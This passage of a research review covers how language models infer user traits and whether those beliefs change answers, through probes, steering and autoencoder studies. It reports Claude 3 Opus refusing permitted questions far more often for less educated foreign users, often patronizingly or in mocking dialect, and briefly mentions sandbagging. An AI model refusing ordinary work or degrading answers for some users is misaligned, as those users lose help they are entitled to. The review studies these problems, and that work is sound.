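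Probes worked almost as well on the 128 compressed numbers as on the full activations, but steering worked better with the compressed numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the average difference between two groups of users in the full activations flipped 21% of the model's answers about the user, against 13% for a random direction. Doing the same with the compressed numbers flipped 78%. The advantage was smaller in OLMo 3 7B (44% with the compressed numbers against 21% with the full activations) and in Qwen3 8B (51% against 38%, with 27% for a random direction).

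The steering was not very precise, since in Llama it also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes. The percentages come from multiple-choice questions about the user, so they measure control over the model's stated beliefs, not over its advice.

### Turning activations into text

With all of these methods, the researcher has to decide what to ask about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, that needs no question. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two trained copies of a model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other uses only that description to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The score is

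1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation),

so 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Their descriptions included user traits that the context implied, such as gender and occupation, even though nobody had asked about the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give unprompted readings like these more weight because a question can suggest its own answer. For example, a decoder asked whether the model thinks a user is Russian might answer yes because that sounds plausible.

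The Russian example comes from an investigation of an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This idea appeared even before the word "vodka" in the message, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions named the eventual language well before the reply and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

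The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired an English translation of a foreign-language prompt with a reply left in the original language. This strongly supports the descriptions, because they led the researchers to a discovery that could be checked independently. It is weaker evidence that the model holds a belief about a person, since such data would also teach a model to guess which language a text was translated from.

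Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on questions with known answers. Scores rose during training, although a language model that read the full text would probably do well on the same questions. The descriptions mostly agreed with the results of sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks activations into recurring features. The researchers also took a description of Opus 4.6 planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changed the rabbit to a mouse, and steered the model with activations rebuilt from the edited description. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

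The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text, and further training didn't make these less common. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred across neighboring tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that false claims about the text are easy to catch but that those about the model's reasoning would be harder to verify. The method also takes a lot of compute. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so it is impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

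Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal itself. They argue that a description can identify an activation well enough for the second copy to rebuild it, yet still describe it wrongly. For instance, if the first copy always wrote "female" for users the model took to be male, and "male" for users it took to be female, the second copy could learn the swap and rebuild the activations just as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that rebuilding still worked well after they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. That makes a code hidden in the exact wording unlikely, but a consistent swap would survive translation. They also found that deleting true claims about the text harmed rebuilding more than deleting false ones did, though the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims.

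Descriptions of a model's activations can still reveal things that the model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3 8B for the age group of bloggers and the native language of essay writers, after removing texts that gave the answer away. With almost all of the 32 prompt wordings, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. A stronger model is therefore better for profiling writers, but the descriptions are useful for finding out what Qwen's activations encode about them.

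Bazzani and Mossing also found that reading a single layer can miss information that is clearer in another. Rewarding accurate claims for a short period at the end of training reduced false claims, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

Even an accurate description may not help predict what the model will do. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading activations and asked them to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. They did no better than agents that had read only the transcript. Researchers who want to know whether a cue changed an answer still have to change the cue, or the belief, and compare the answers.

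## Does the belief about the user cause the answer to change?

A model can hold information that it does not use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed this for grammar in BERT, an early language model. They trained linear probes to read grammatical properties from BERT's activations. Then they deleted each property by removing directions from the activations, one at a time, until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. After each property was deleted, they checked how well BERT still predicted the words of a sentence.

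A probe identified where a phrase began with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet deleting that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Deleting the part of speech, such as noun or verb, reduced word-prediction accuracy to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90%, so most of the drop came from the missing information rather than general damage. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the size of the drop in word-prediction accuracy.

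Activations can also affect a model's output when a probe can read little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects, where swapping such activations changed the count. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use an attribute.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, give an example closer to user modelling, though it concerns applicants rather than users. They tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with typically Black names and 27.27% of those with typically White names. Its activations still differed between the two groups, and the difference grew through most of the layers.

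Tripathy and Buckmann then added up to 40 times the average difference to the activations. In the middle layers, this turned nearly all of 32 approvals for White-associated names into denials. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction for rejected applications with Black-associated names had little effect, though in Qwen2.5 14B the imbalance was reversed. The information can therefore change a decision when amplified, but the nearly equal approval rates suggest that it rarely does so otherwise.

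A matched comparison tests whether the cue changes the answer. Removing a direction from the activations tests whether the model was relying on the belief it represents. Adding a direction tests what the model could do with that belief. The evidence is strongest when the cue changes the answer and the change shrinks after researchers remove what the cue added to the activations.

### Estimating the effect from outside the model

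Jin and colleagues wanted to know whether the background a model infers affects its answer. In the notation of causal inference, there is an effect if

P(answer | do) ≠ P(answer | do),

where "do" means that the researcher sets the background instead of merely observing it. They had no way to set it inside the model, so they devised an *indirect intervention*:

1. Choose two backgrounds, such as American and British.
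2. Take a question worded as a person with the first background would word it.
3. Reword it for the second background and keep the meaning the same.
4. Collect the model's answer to each version.
5. Repeat this for many questions and test whether the paired answers differ.

If the answers are numbers or scores, the last step is to compare the average difference within pairs with the averages produced by randomly flipping the signs of the differences. If the background had no effect, either version would be equally likely to score higher, so random flips would often produce an average as large as the real one. If they almost never do, the background probably affects the answers.

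For free text, Jin and colleagues instead rate the similarity of the two answers from 0 to 1 and count the pairs that fall below a chosen threshold. If far more than half do, they conclude that the model personalizes. Models often word the same answer differently from one run to the next, so with a threshold very close to 1, almost any model would seem to personalize.

The estimator also relies on Jin and colleagues' causal graph, which assumes that the text can affect the answer only through its meaning or through the background the model infers. Under that assumption, if the meaning stays fixed, any change in the answer must come from the inferred background. But the word "tube" could make London more likely in the answer through association alone, and the estimator would count that as personalization. Jin and colleagues argue that if the model infers a different background from the intended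 one, the measured difference will be too small, so the mismatch could hide an effect but should not create one.

### From cues to film recommendations

Yan and colleagues also looked inside the model. They had GPT-4o write matched five-turn conversations with one cue in each user turn, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference. The neutral version replaced each cue with a filler and kept the topics of the assistant's turns the same. No conversation named the user's group, and all ended with the same request for five films.

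Yan and colleagues tested nine cue conditions: Black, Asian and White; male and female; and child, adolescent, adult and older adult. They ran 50 pairs for each condition on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 (14B).

They measured the change in recommendations in two ways. The first is how much the plot summaries of the two film lists differ in subject matter. The second is the share of films in the cued list that GPT-4o associated with the cued group, minus the same share in the neutral list. *Moonlight*, for example, counts as associated with Black culture. A human relabelled 90 of the films and agreed with GPT-4o on 93% for race and 83% for gender, but only 63% for age, so the second measure is least reliable for age.

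The recommendations changed significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and condition. Chance would explain four or five of these, because each combination was tested twice at the 5% level. Cues that the user was Black or that the user was a child changed the film recommendations in all five models, while cues that the user was White changed them in none.

That null result may have occurred because the models' neutral recommendations were already the ones they would give a White user, or because the White cues were too weak. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, so it does not show that the models failed to detect the cues.

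To measure what a cue did inside the model, Yan and colleagues took the *contrast* between the two runs at a given layer,

ΔA = A(cued conversation) − A(neutral conversation),

where A is the list of activations at the last token before the reply. They then divided its length by the length of the activations for the film request on its own:

s = ‖ΔA‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖.

If the request alone has length 100 and the contrast has length 15, the normalised size s is 0.15. Dividing by the length of the request alone puts layers with large and small activations on a common scale.

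They chose the layers by *activation patching*. They ran the neutral conversation but replaced the last token's activations at one layer with those from the cued conversation. A layer ranked highly if this moved the model's probabilities for the first output token close to those of the cued run. They averaged s over the ten highest-ranked layers.

Conversations with larger contrasts generally had larger changes in their film lists. For Black cues, the contrast's correlation with the change in plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models, and its correlation with the share of associated films ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. The highest correlation was 0.87, between the contrast and the change in plots for Asian cues in Llama, so the contrast accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in that change between conversations. For White cues, the correlation with the change in plots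 never exceeded 0.34.

These correlations are weaker evidence of causation than they look. Yan and colleagues selected the layers because activations there affected the output, so some correlation was already likely. The size s also doesn't show what a contrast represents. One contrast could reflect a guess about the user's race, and another of the same size could reflect a change of subject.

### Two cues at once

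Real users give several cues at once. In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues wrote four-turn conversations with two cues for each of two user attributes. They compared these with versions that replaced one attribute's cues with neutral filler.

In Llama 3 8B, the effect of race cues depended on the gender cues that accompanied them. The table shows how much the share of films that GPT-4o associated with any racial group changed from the neutral conversation.

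| | Female cues | Male cues |
|---|---|---|
| Black cues | +0.216 | +0.004 |
| White cues | −0.048 | −0.092 |
| **Black minus White** | **+0.264** | **+0.096** |

Replacing White cues with Black ones raised the share by 0.26 with female cues and by 0.10 with male cues, or about 1.3 films and half a film in a list of five. The interaction is the difference between these increases, 0.264 − 0.096 = 0.168, and would be zero if the race and gender cues acted independently. With male cues, Black cues barely changed the share, and the gap arose because White cues lowered it.

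An audit that varied only race would miss this pattern. But it is not a general rule about how models treat Black women. Yan and colleagues tested 405 interactions, and only 12 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, none of them in Mistral or Qwen3 8B.

Two cues together also had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the three smaller models, the change in plots was 28% to 38% smaller than that sum. If each cue alone produced a change of 0.10, the two together would produce about 0.12 to 0.14 instead of 0.20. One reason may be that the films associated with each group compete for the same five places.

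The measure itself may explain part of the shortfall. Almost any edit to a conversation could change a few films, and the sum counts this background change twice, while the combined conversation includes it once. Yan and colleagues ran another test on the shares of associated films, which avoids the problem by adding the neutral result back:

combined − first alone − second alone + neutral.

For the first attribute's films, this averaged −0.0007, almost exactly what simple addition predicts. The 28% to 38% range therefore describes how far the plots moved, and does not mean that stereotyped films always fell short by that much.

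Both attributes affected the models' internal states. A weighted sum of the two separate contrasts matched the combined contrast better than either did alone. The average fit was 0.65 for the sum and 0.44 for the better single contrast, where 1 is a perfect fit. In Llama's conversations with race and gender cues, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80.

### Removing what the cue added

Yan and colleagues then averaged the contrasts for each attribute into a single direction v, and took it out while the model was writing its recommendations:

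h′ = h − α(v · h)v.

Setting α = 1 removes the part along v exactly. The experiments also used values up to 5. At α = 5, the part along v is multiplied by −4, which pushes the model strongly in the opposite direction.

Exact removal is the cleaner test, and its effects were modest. In Qwen3 8B, with race and age cues present, removing the race direction lowered the share of race-associated films by 0.06, or about one fewer film in every three or four lists. A random change of the same size raised the share by 0.01. Exact removal significantly reduced the targeted films in three of the 18 combinations of model, attribute pair and target tested across Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B.

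When Yan and colleagues used the best strength for each combination, the number rose to seven. In Mistral, pushing against the gender direction at α = 5 lowered the share of gender-associated films by 0.17 and left the share of race-associated films almost unchanged. In Qwen3 8B, pushing against the race direction lowered the share of race-associated films by 0.13, but it also lowered the share of age-associated films by 0.10. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 percentage points. The intervention usually changed the recommendations more than telling the model to ignore demographics did.

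For race in Qwen3 8B, this is good evidence that the activations along the direction helped cause the change. It is less clear what the direction represents. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black culture because the model takes them to be Black, or because the conversation was about Black culture. Yan and colleagues say their design cannot separate these explanations, and they do not claim that the model infers an identity first.

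### Writing a belief into the model

Holmov and colleagues started from the belief itself. In their method, *Belief Self-Distillation*, described earlier, a *teacher* model reads the conversation. The method compresses the teacher's activations and adds the result to the *student*, a copy of the model that has not seen the conversation. The student gets only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high.

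A matrix A compresses the teacher's activations h_T, at one layer and the last token, into a *user vector* of 128 numbers:

v = A h_T.

A second matrix, B, turns those numbers back into activations and adds them to the student's:

h_S′ = h_S + Bv.

Training adjusts only A and B, so that the student's answers match those the model gives when it can read the conversation. The loss for one question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

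Σₖ b(k) log [b(k) / b̂(k)],

where b(k) is the probability of option k given the conversation, and b̂(k) is the student's. Suppose the model that has read the conversation gives "male" 0.8 and "female" 0.2. A student that gives each 0.5 has a loss of about 0.19, and one that matches exactly has a loss of zero. The student can match only if the 128 numbers carry the belief.

Holmov and colleagues used about 58,000 texts, a little under half of them real conversations between people and ChatGPT and the rest adversarial prompts. Steering with the user vectors flipped 78% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about the user, compared with 21% for ordinary steering. This worked partly because training had found a good place to write the belief. When they kept the user vectors but replaced the trained matrix B with a random one, the trained matrix did better for 85 of 86 attribute changes in Llama, 71 in OLMo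 3 7B and 62 in Qwen3 8B.

Some of the leakage to other attributes, where 37% of Llama's answers flipped, could be sensible inference. If a model's estimate of a user's income falls, its guess about their education may reasonably change too. But the leakage complicates any causal claim, because if the model then suggests cheaper hotels, the cause might be the inferred income or something else that changed with it.

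Holmov and colleagues mostly give individual examples for requests that aren't about the user, such as a story whose main character changes or a different film recommendation. They also found that a user's inferred intent affects whether the model refuses a request. Choi and colleagues have stronger evidence on everyday questions, because steering with their all-layer decoder changed the model's answers along with its belief about the user.

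### Stated traits and inferred ones

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on stated traits work on natural conversations. They put statements such as "I don't have much money" before unrelated tasks and trained probes on these prompts. On a measure that weights every group equally, the probes scored about 0.98 on new prompts of the same kind in all three models, but about 0.40 on natural conversations, where chance is 0.34. Probes trained on the model's beliefs in natural conversations scored about 0.70 on such conversations.

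The comparison favors the second set of probes, because their training labels came from the same multiple-choice procedure as the test labels. The first set was also trained on short, artificial prompts but tested on ordinary chats. On a second measure, which considers only how well a probe ranks the cases, the first set still scored about 0.66, where chance is 0.50.

Still, the drop matters for causal experiments. If a model represents "I'm a woman" differently from a conversation that merely suggests the user is a woman, then steering along the first representation may be weak evidence of how the second affects an answer.

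### The default user

The user vectors of different people were very similar. Their average cosine similarity to the overall mean was 0.89 to 0.92 in the three models (1 means the same direction). Holmov and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of a typical vector is specific to the user.

They therefore treat the mean as a *default user*, the person a model assumes before it has much evidence. According to the probes, this user was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned. The probes were confident only about the good intentions (0.98).

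A default like this would help explain why some cues change answers more than others, because a cue that matches what the model already assumes adds little. That fits the null result for White cues, though Holmov and colleagues measured continent, not race. The details of the default are uncertain, because Choi and colleagues' tests of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, pointed to an American user and, in stories, a woman. Holmov and colleagues also note that the default they found reflects the conversations they averaged.

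With the default subtracted, conversations that had similar user vectors in one model tended to have similar vectors in the other two. The average agreement between models was 0.75, compared with 0.01 after shuffling, where 1 means the models arranged users identically apart from rotation and scaling.

Holmov and colleagues also fitted a rotation that maps one model's user vectors onto another's. They tested it on conversations where the two models' beliefs about the user differed. The second model's probe recovered the first model's belief from the rotated vector in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation. So some findings about one model's user vectors may apply to other models. But the test did not show whether the transferred belief would change the second model's answers.

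### How far the causal evidence reaches

Jin and colleagues tested models as large as GPT-4, but only by changing the wording of questions. Yan and colleagues removed directions only in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Holmov and colleagues also used models in that range. Larger models may infer more from the same conversation, and developers may have trained them harder not to act on what they infer.

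Yan and colleagues also put a cue in every user turn, which makes an effect easier to find than in an ordinary chat. In a 2026 study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that differences between demographic groups in high-stakes answers were often statistically significant but small.

A direction's effect may change even within a single conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes steering a model on questions about chakras, the energy centers of some Indian spiritual traditions. The same intervention pushed the answers one way in an empty prompt and the opposite way after a long conversation about chakras. A direction that researchers found in five-turn dialogues might likewise have a different effect after fifty turns.

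Belief Self-Distillation also reads and writes at only one layer of each model, so it can miss beliefs that are clearer at other layers. It learns only what helps to answer questions about 13 attributes that the researchers chose in advance. These don't include age or occupation, so if a model changed its advice because it took the user for a retired nurse, the 128 numbers might not encode that belief.

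## Do users who seem less educated or less fluent get worse answers?

Researchers have used exam questions to test whether models serve some users worse than others. These questions have right answers, whereas it is hard to say whether a change in a film recommendation leaves the user worse off.

Perez and colleagues ran an early test in 2022. They described the user as either "very educated" or "very uneducated" and asked questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. They used the word *sandbagging* for giving less accurate answers to users who seem less educated, though it now more often means deliberately doing badly on a test. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, point out that the earlier test used no publicly available models and reported no baseline. Without a score for prompts that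 give no information about the user, a gap could mean that the "uneducated" user got worse answers or that the "educated" one got better ones.

### A biography before the question

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all from 2024 and now superseded, on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They began each prompt with a short first-person biography that conveyed the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. They also added a baseline in which the model saw only the question.

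The biographies, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues print in an extended version of the paper, make the traits obvious. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'". Alexei, from a Russian village, writes, "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" Both state the trait and demonstrate it. The experiment therefore shows mostly explicit personalization, where a model responds to a trait it has been told about. It does not show that the model would guess the trait from an ordinary message. The closest everyday case to the experiment is probably ChatGPT's memory.

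On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no biography. On SciQ, the drop for less educated users was clear only for Claude. To isolate the effect of education, Poole-Dayan and colleagues then wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

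| Model and questions | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
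| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy depended mainly on the combination of user traits. On SciQ, low education lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for the American user and 25.5 points for the Iranian user. GPT-4 showed no significant differences.

The user's education doesn't explain Llama's results. Its SciQ score fell with every biography, and was lower for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA, most of the biographies raised its score. A paragraph of irrelevant text may be enough to disrupt a small model's answers.

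In another test, the researchers adapted real biographies of PhD students from the United States, Iran and China. Country made almost no difference for GPT-4 and Llama. Claude scored up to 6 points below its baseline for the Iranians on TruthfulQA and up to 4 points above it for the Chinese. With less educated versions of these users, GPT-4 lost 2 to 3 points on SciQ, and Claude fell to about 80% for the Iranians. Claude scored about 10 points lower, 69.3%, for the less educated Iranian in the table, so the details of a single biography matter a great deal. Each cell of the table is based on thousands of answers to one invented person.

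Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions with no biography and 3.0% of those from less educated Americans. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama refused no more often than it did without a biography. Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly, so Claude's lower scores include both refusals and wrong answers. Claude told one less educated Russian user that it was not comfortable discussing bombs and suggested fishing or folk music instead. With no biography, it correctly answered "nuclear bombs".

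The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, and in less than 1% of those to highly educated users. If the 43.7% rate also holds for less educated foreigners alone, about 5% of Claude's replies to them were refusals of this kind.

Some of these replies look like role-playing. When asked how to beat inflation, Claude began with the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English" and explained that people in "my village" do not worry about such things. The prompt included no instructions for using the biography, so Claude may have given some wrong answers because it was playing Alexei rather than adapting to him as the user.

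### Changing only the writing

A model can also give different advice when nobody describes the user's education. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed how patients' messages were written but kept the medical facts the same. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Palmyra-Med 20B, a medical model, on 61 questions about cancer care and 147 health questions from Reddit. Two of their nine changes, typing errors and extra spaces, represented patients with limited English or little experience with technology.

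Gourabathina and colleagues then used Llama 3 8B to record whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have something like a lab test. Because a model's advice can vary between runs, they subtracted the changes they saw when rerunning the original message. The table shows the remaining changes in advice on managing at home, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Care reduced | Care wrongly reduced |
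|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

"Care reduced" means the model switched to telling the patient to manage at home, and "wrongly" means clinicians had judged otherwise. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but figures of that size include changes in either direction.

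These results are weak evidence of a penalty for seeming uneducated. Typing errors reduced care less than any other change in the table, while capitals and lowercase letters both reduced it. Overall accuracy did not change, so improvements elsewhere must have offset the cases where care was wrongly reduced. In a separate test on simulated consultations, diagnostic accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points under each of seven changes, including swapping the patient's gender. General fragility explains such similar drops more easily than seven different guesses about the patient. Gourabathina and colleagues also describe the problem as brittleness and do not claim that any particular change reliably shifts the advice in one direction.

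The fragility still matters because people do write like this. According to MIT News, the same team later found that such changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians. But recommending less care is not always a mistake. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models recommend self-management less often than clinicians do and order too many tests. The last column of the table is therefore the most concerning.

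### Simpler, incomplete or wrong

A simply worded answer can contain every fact in one that is harder to read, but it can also be false or leave out important information, such as a warning sign that means someone should see a doctor.

Readability formulas detect only the wording. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, for example, estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

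A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 12. Rewriting it with 10 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word lowers the score to about 5, and the rewrite can keep all the content.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) showed that a model's representation of its user's expertise can produce this kind of change. They steered Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B along the average difference between statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and statements from beginners. Steering towards expertise made answers to work-related questions harder to read, and steering away from it made them easier. They did not measure whether the easier answers were less accurate.

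Xu, Yang and colleagues tried to separate the two in *MIRA* (2026). They wrote 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial styles, and with signs of high or low health literacy. The low-literacy versions asked for the same information in less technical, less structured language. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B almost never avoided a question. Two medically trained reviewers checked 230 replies and found no factual errors, though a sample of that size could miss an error rate of about 1%.

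But the replies to low-literacy wording left out more substance in all five models, by an average of 0.12 points on a five-point scale. Colloquial style alone had no such effect. Differences between models were larger, with Llama's replies scoring 0.6 to 0.8 points worse than the other models'. GPT-5.4-mini scored the replies, and its scores mostly matched those of human reviewers. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the missing information led anyone to a worse decision.

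In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found no significant drop in accuracy for questions written in a low-literacy style. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite medical exam questions in the style of different users, and gave them to GPT-5.4-mini. It answered 82.4% correctly in the low-literacy style and 82.9% in the style of a college graduate. The confidence interval makes a drop of more than about 2 points unlikely. However, the rewritten questions kept every clinical fact, and a real patient who struggles to describe a symptom might leave some out.

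Writing tasks show a clearer gap. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate Chinese requests from real chats into English at four levels of quality. They varied content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation. Across 34 open-weight models, a one-level improvement in one of these features went with answers 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. By comparison, a tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of about 0.21 points.

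Part of that gap may come from what the requests contained. Zhou and colleagues asked for vague ideas at the lowest level of content, and the model that graded the answers compared each one with a full translation of the request. In pairs of requests with similar meaning, better spelling and punctuation were still associated with better answers, but better grammar was associated with worse ones, which is hard to reconcile with a general penalty for broken English.

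For 2026 models, the evidence points more to less complete or lower-quality answers than to false ones. It cannot show that the large effects in Claude 3 Opus have disappeared, because the newer tests varied the wording and gave no user biography.

### Why the answers might differ

The simplest explanation is that badly written questions are hard to understand. This may explain some of the gap in writing tasks, where vague requests got worse answers. It cannot explain the biography results, because the questions were the same with every biography. A biography might still distract a weak model, though.

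Models may also imitate what they saw in training. If badly written questions tend to get poor answers online, a model trained to predict text could learn to answer them poorly too. Claude's mock dialect looks like imitation, and Zhou and colleagues found that replies mirrored a request's organization and vocabulary, though not its spelling mistakes. Newer models seem less likely to imitate ignorance by accident. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and found that most models' accuracy hardly changed even when they were told to answer reading questions as students of low, medium or high proficiency.

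Preference training could also worsen answers for these users in two ways. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a topic reward answers that confirm their misconceptions, so a model could learn to give such answers to people who seem uneducated. Consistent with this, GPT-4 and Llama lost more accuracy for less educated users on the TruthfulQA questions designed to trip models up, but imitation would produce the same pattern. Training could also teach a model to withhold an answer to protect the user. Claude told one user that it "would not want to guess and possibly mislead you". Such training might explain why a model refuses to answer, but not why it chooses a wrong option.

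Simplification can't explain a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question either, since option B is no simpler than option A. It is consistent with the health answers that left things out. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that models may infer low expertise from the user's wording and then cut medical content along with the jargon. Users do want some adaptation, and *ELI-Why* (2025) treats fitting explanations to a reader's education as a goal. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) describes an alternative in which users pick the level, so the model doesn't have to guess.

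Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Trouble reading the question | The model also restates the question wrongly |
| Imitation of training text | The effect appears before preference training and follows the writing style |
| Pleasing or protecting the user | The effect appears after preference training and follows the user's apparent education |
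| Simplification | The missing facts return when the user asks for full detail |

To separate the effects of writing style and education, a study needs users in whom the two conflict, such as a physicist who writes broken English or a fluent writer who left school at 14. Poole-Dayan and colleagues included one such user, Dr. Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is "not so perfect". All three models were less accurate on TruthfulQA for non-native speakers like her, which suggests that education was not the only cause. But her biography also names her country and says outright that her English is imperfect.

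Steering could test more directly whether the model's belief about the user lowers its accuracy. While a model answers exam questions from users like Alexei, researchers could remove the expertise direction that Fuentes and Mueller found. If this restored accuracy and removing a random direction did not, the model's low estimate of the user would be part of the cause.

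## How do cues of race, gender and age change advice and recommendations?

Exam questions have the same right answer for everyone, but two people can reasonably get different advice. A user may welcome film or restaurant suggestions that fit their background, but advice on whether to see a doctor about a symptom should rarely depend on a guess about the user's race. The size of the measured effects depends heavily on the task and on how the researchers scored the model's answers.

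### Dialect and names

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the *matched guise*, a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave models tweets in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and tweets in standard American English. Some tweets were translations of each other and others were unrelated. The researchers then had the models complete a sentence like "a person who says this tends to be", without mentioning race in any prompt, and compared the probabilities of words such as "intelligent" and "lazy" between the two dialects.

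Researchers tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now superseded. When a prompt named African Americans, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with them were all positive. When the prompt instead contained text in African American English without naming the speaker's race, the top adjectives were all negative.

The models also matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard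 writing could not explain the stereotypes.

A verdict should not depend on dialect. The experiment shows which associations a model might draw on when a user writes in the dialect. It does not measure implicit personalization, because the models were judging the author of a tweet, not helping a user.

Newer models still handle the two dialects differently. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models gave standard English continuations a higher probability, even after text in African American English. Results were mixed when the models had to choose between a continuation in each dialect after such text. Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose African American English 63.4% of the time. Preferring standard English is not itself a negative judgement, and some users would want it in a cover letter. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies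 Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the two versions of a tweet separately and together. It found more bias when the models rated them together, though a chatbot normally receives only the version its user wrote.

OpenAI's study of names, also from 2024, found much smaller effects. Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million opening messages from real ChatGPT users and varied only the user's name. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers, without being told which name went with which answer, and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype.

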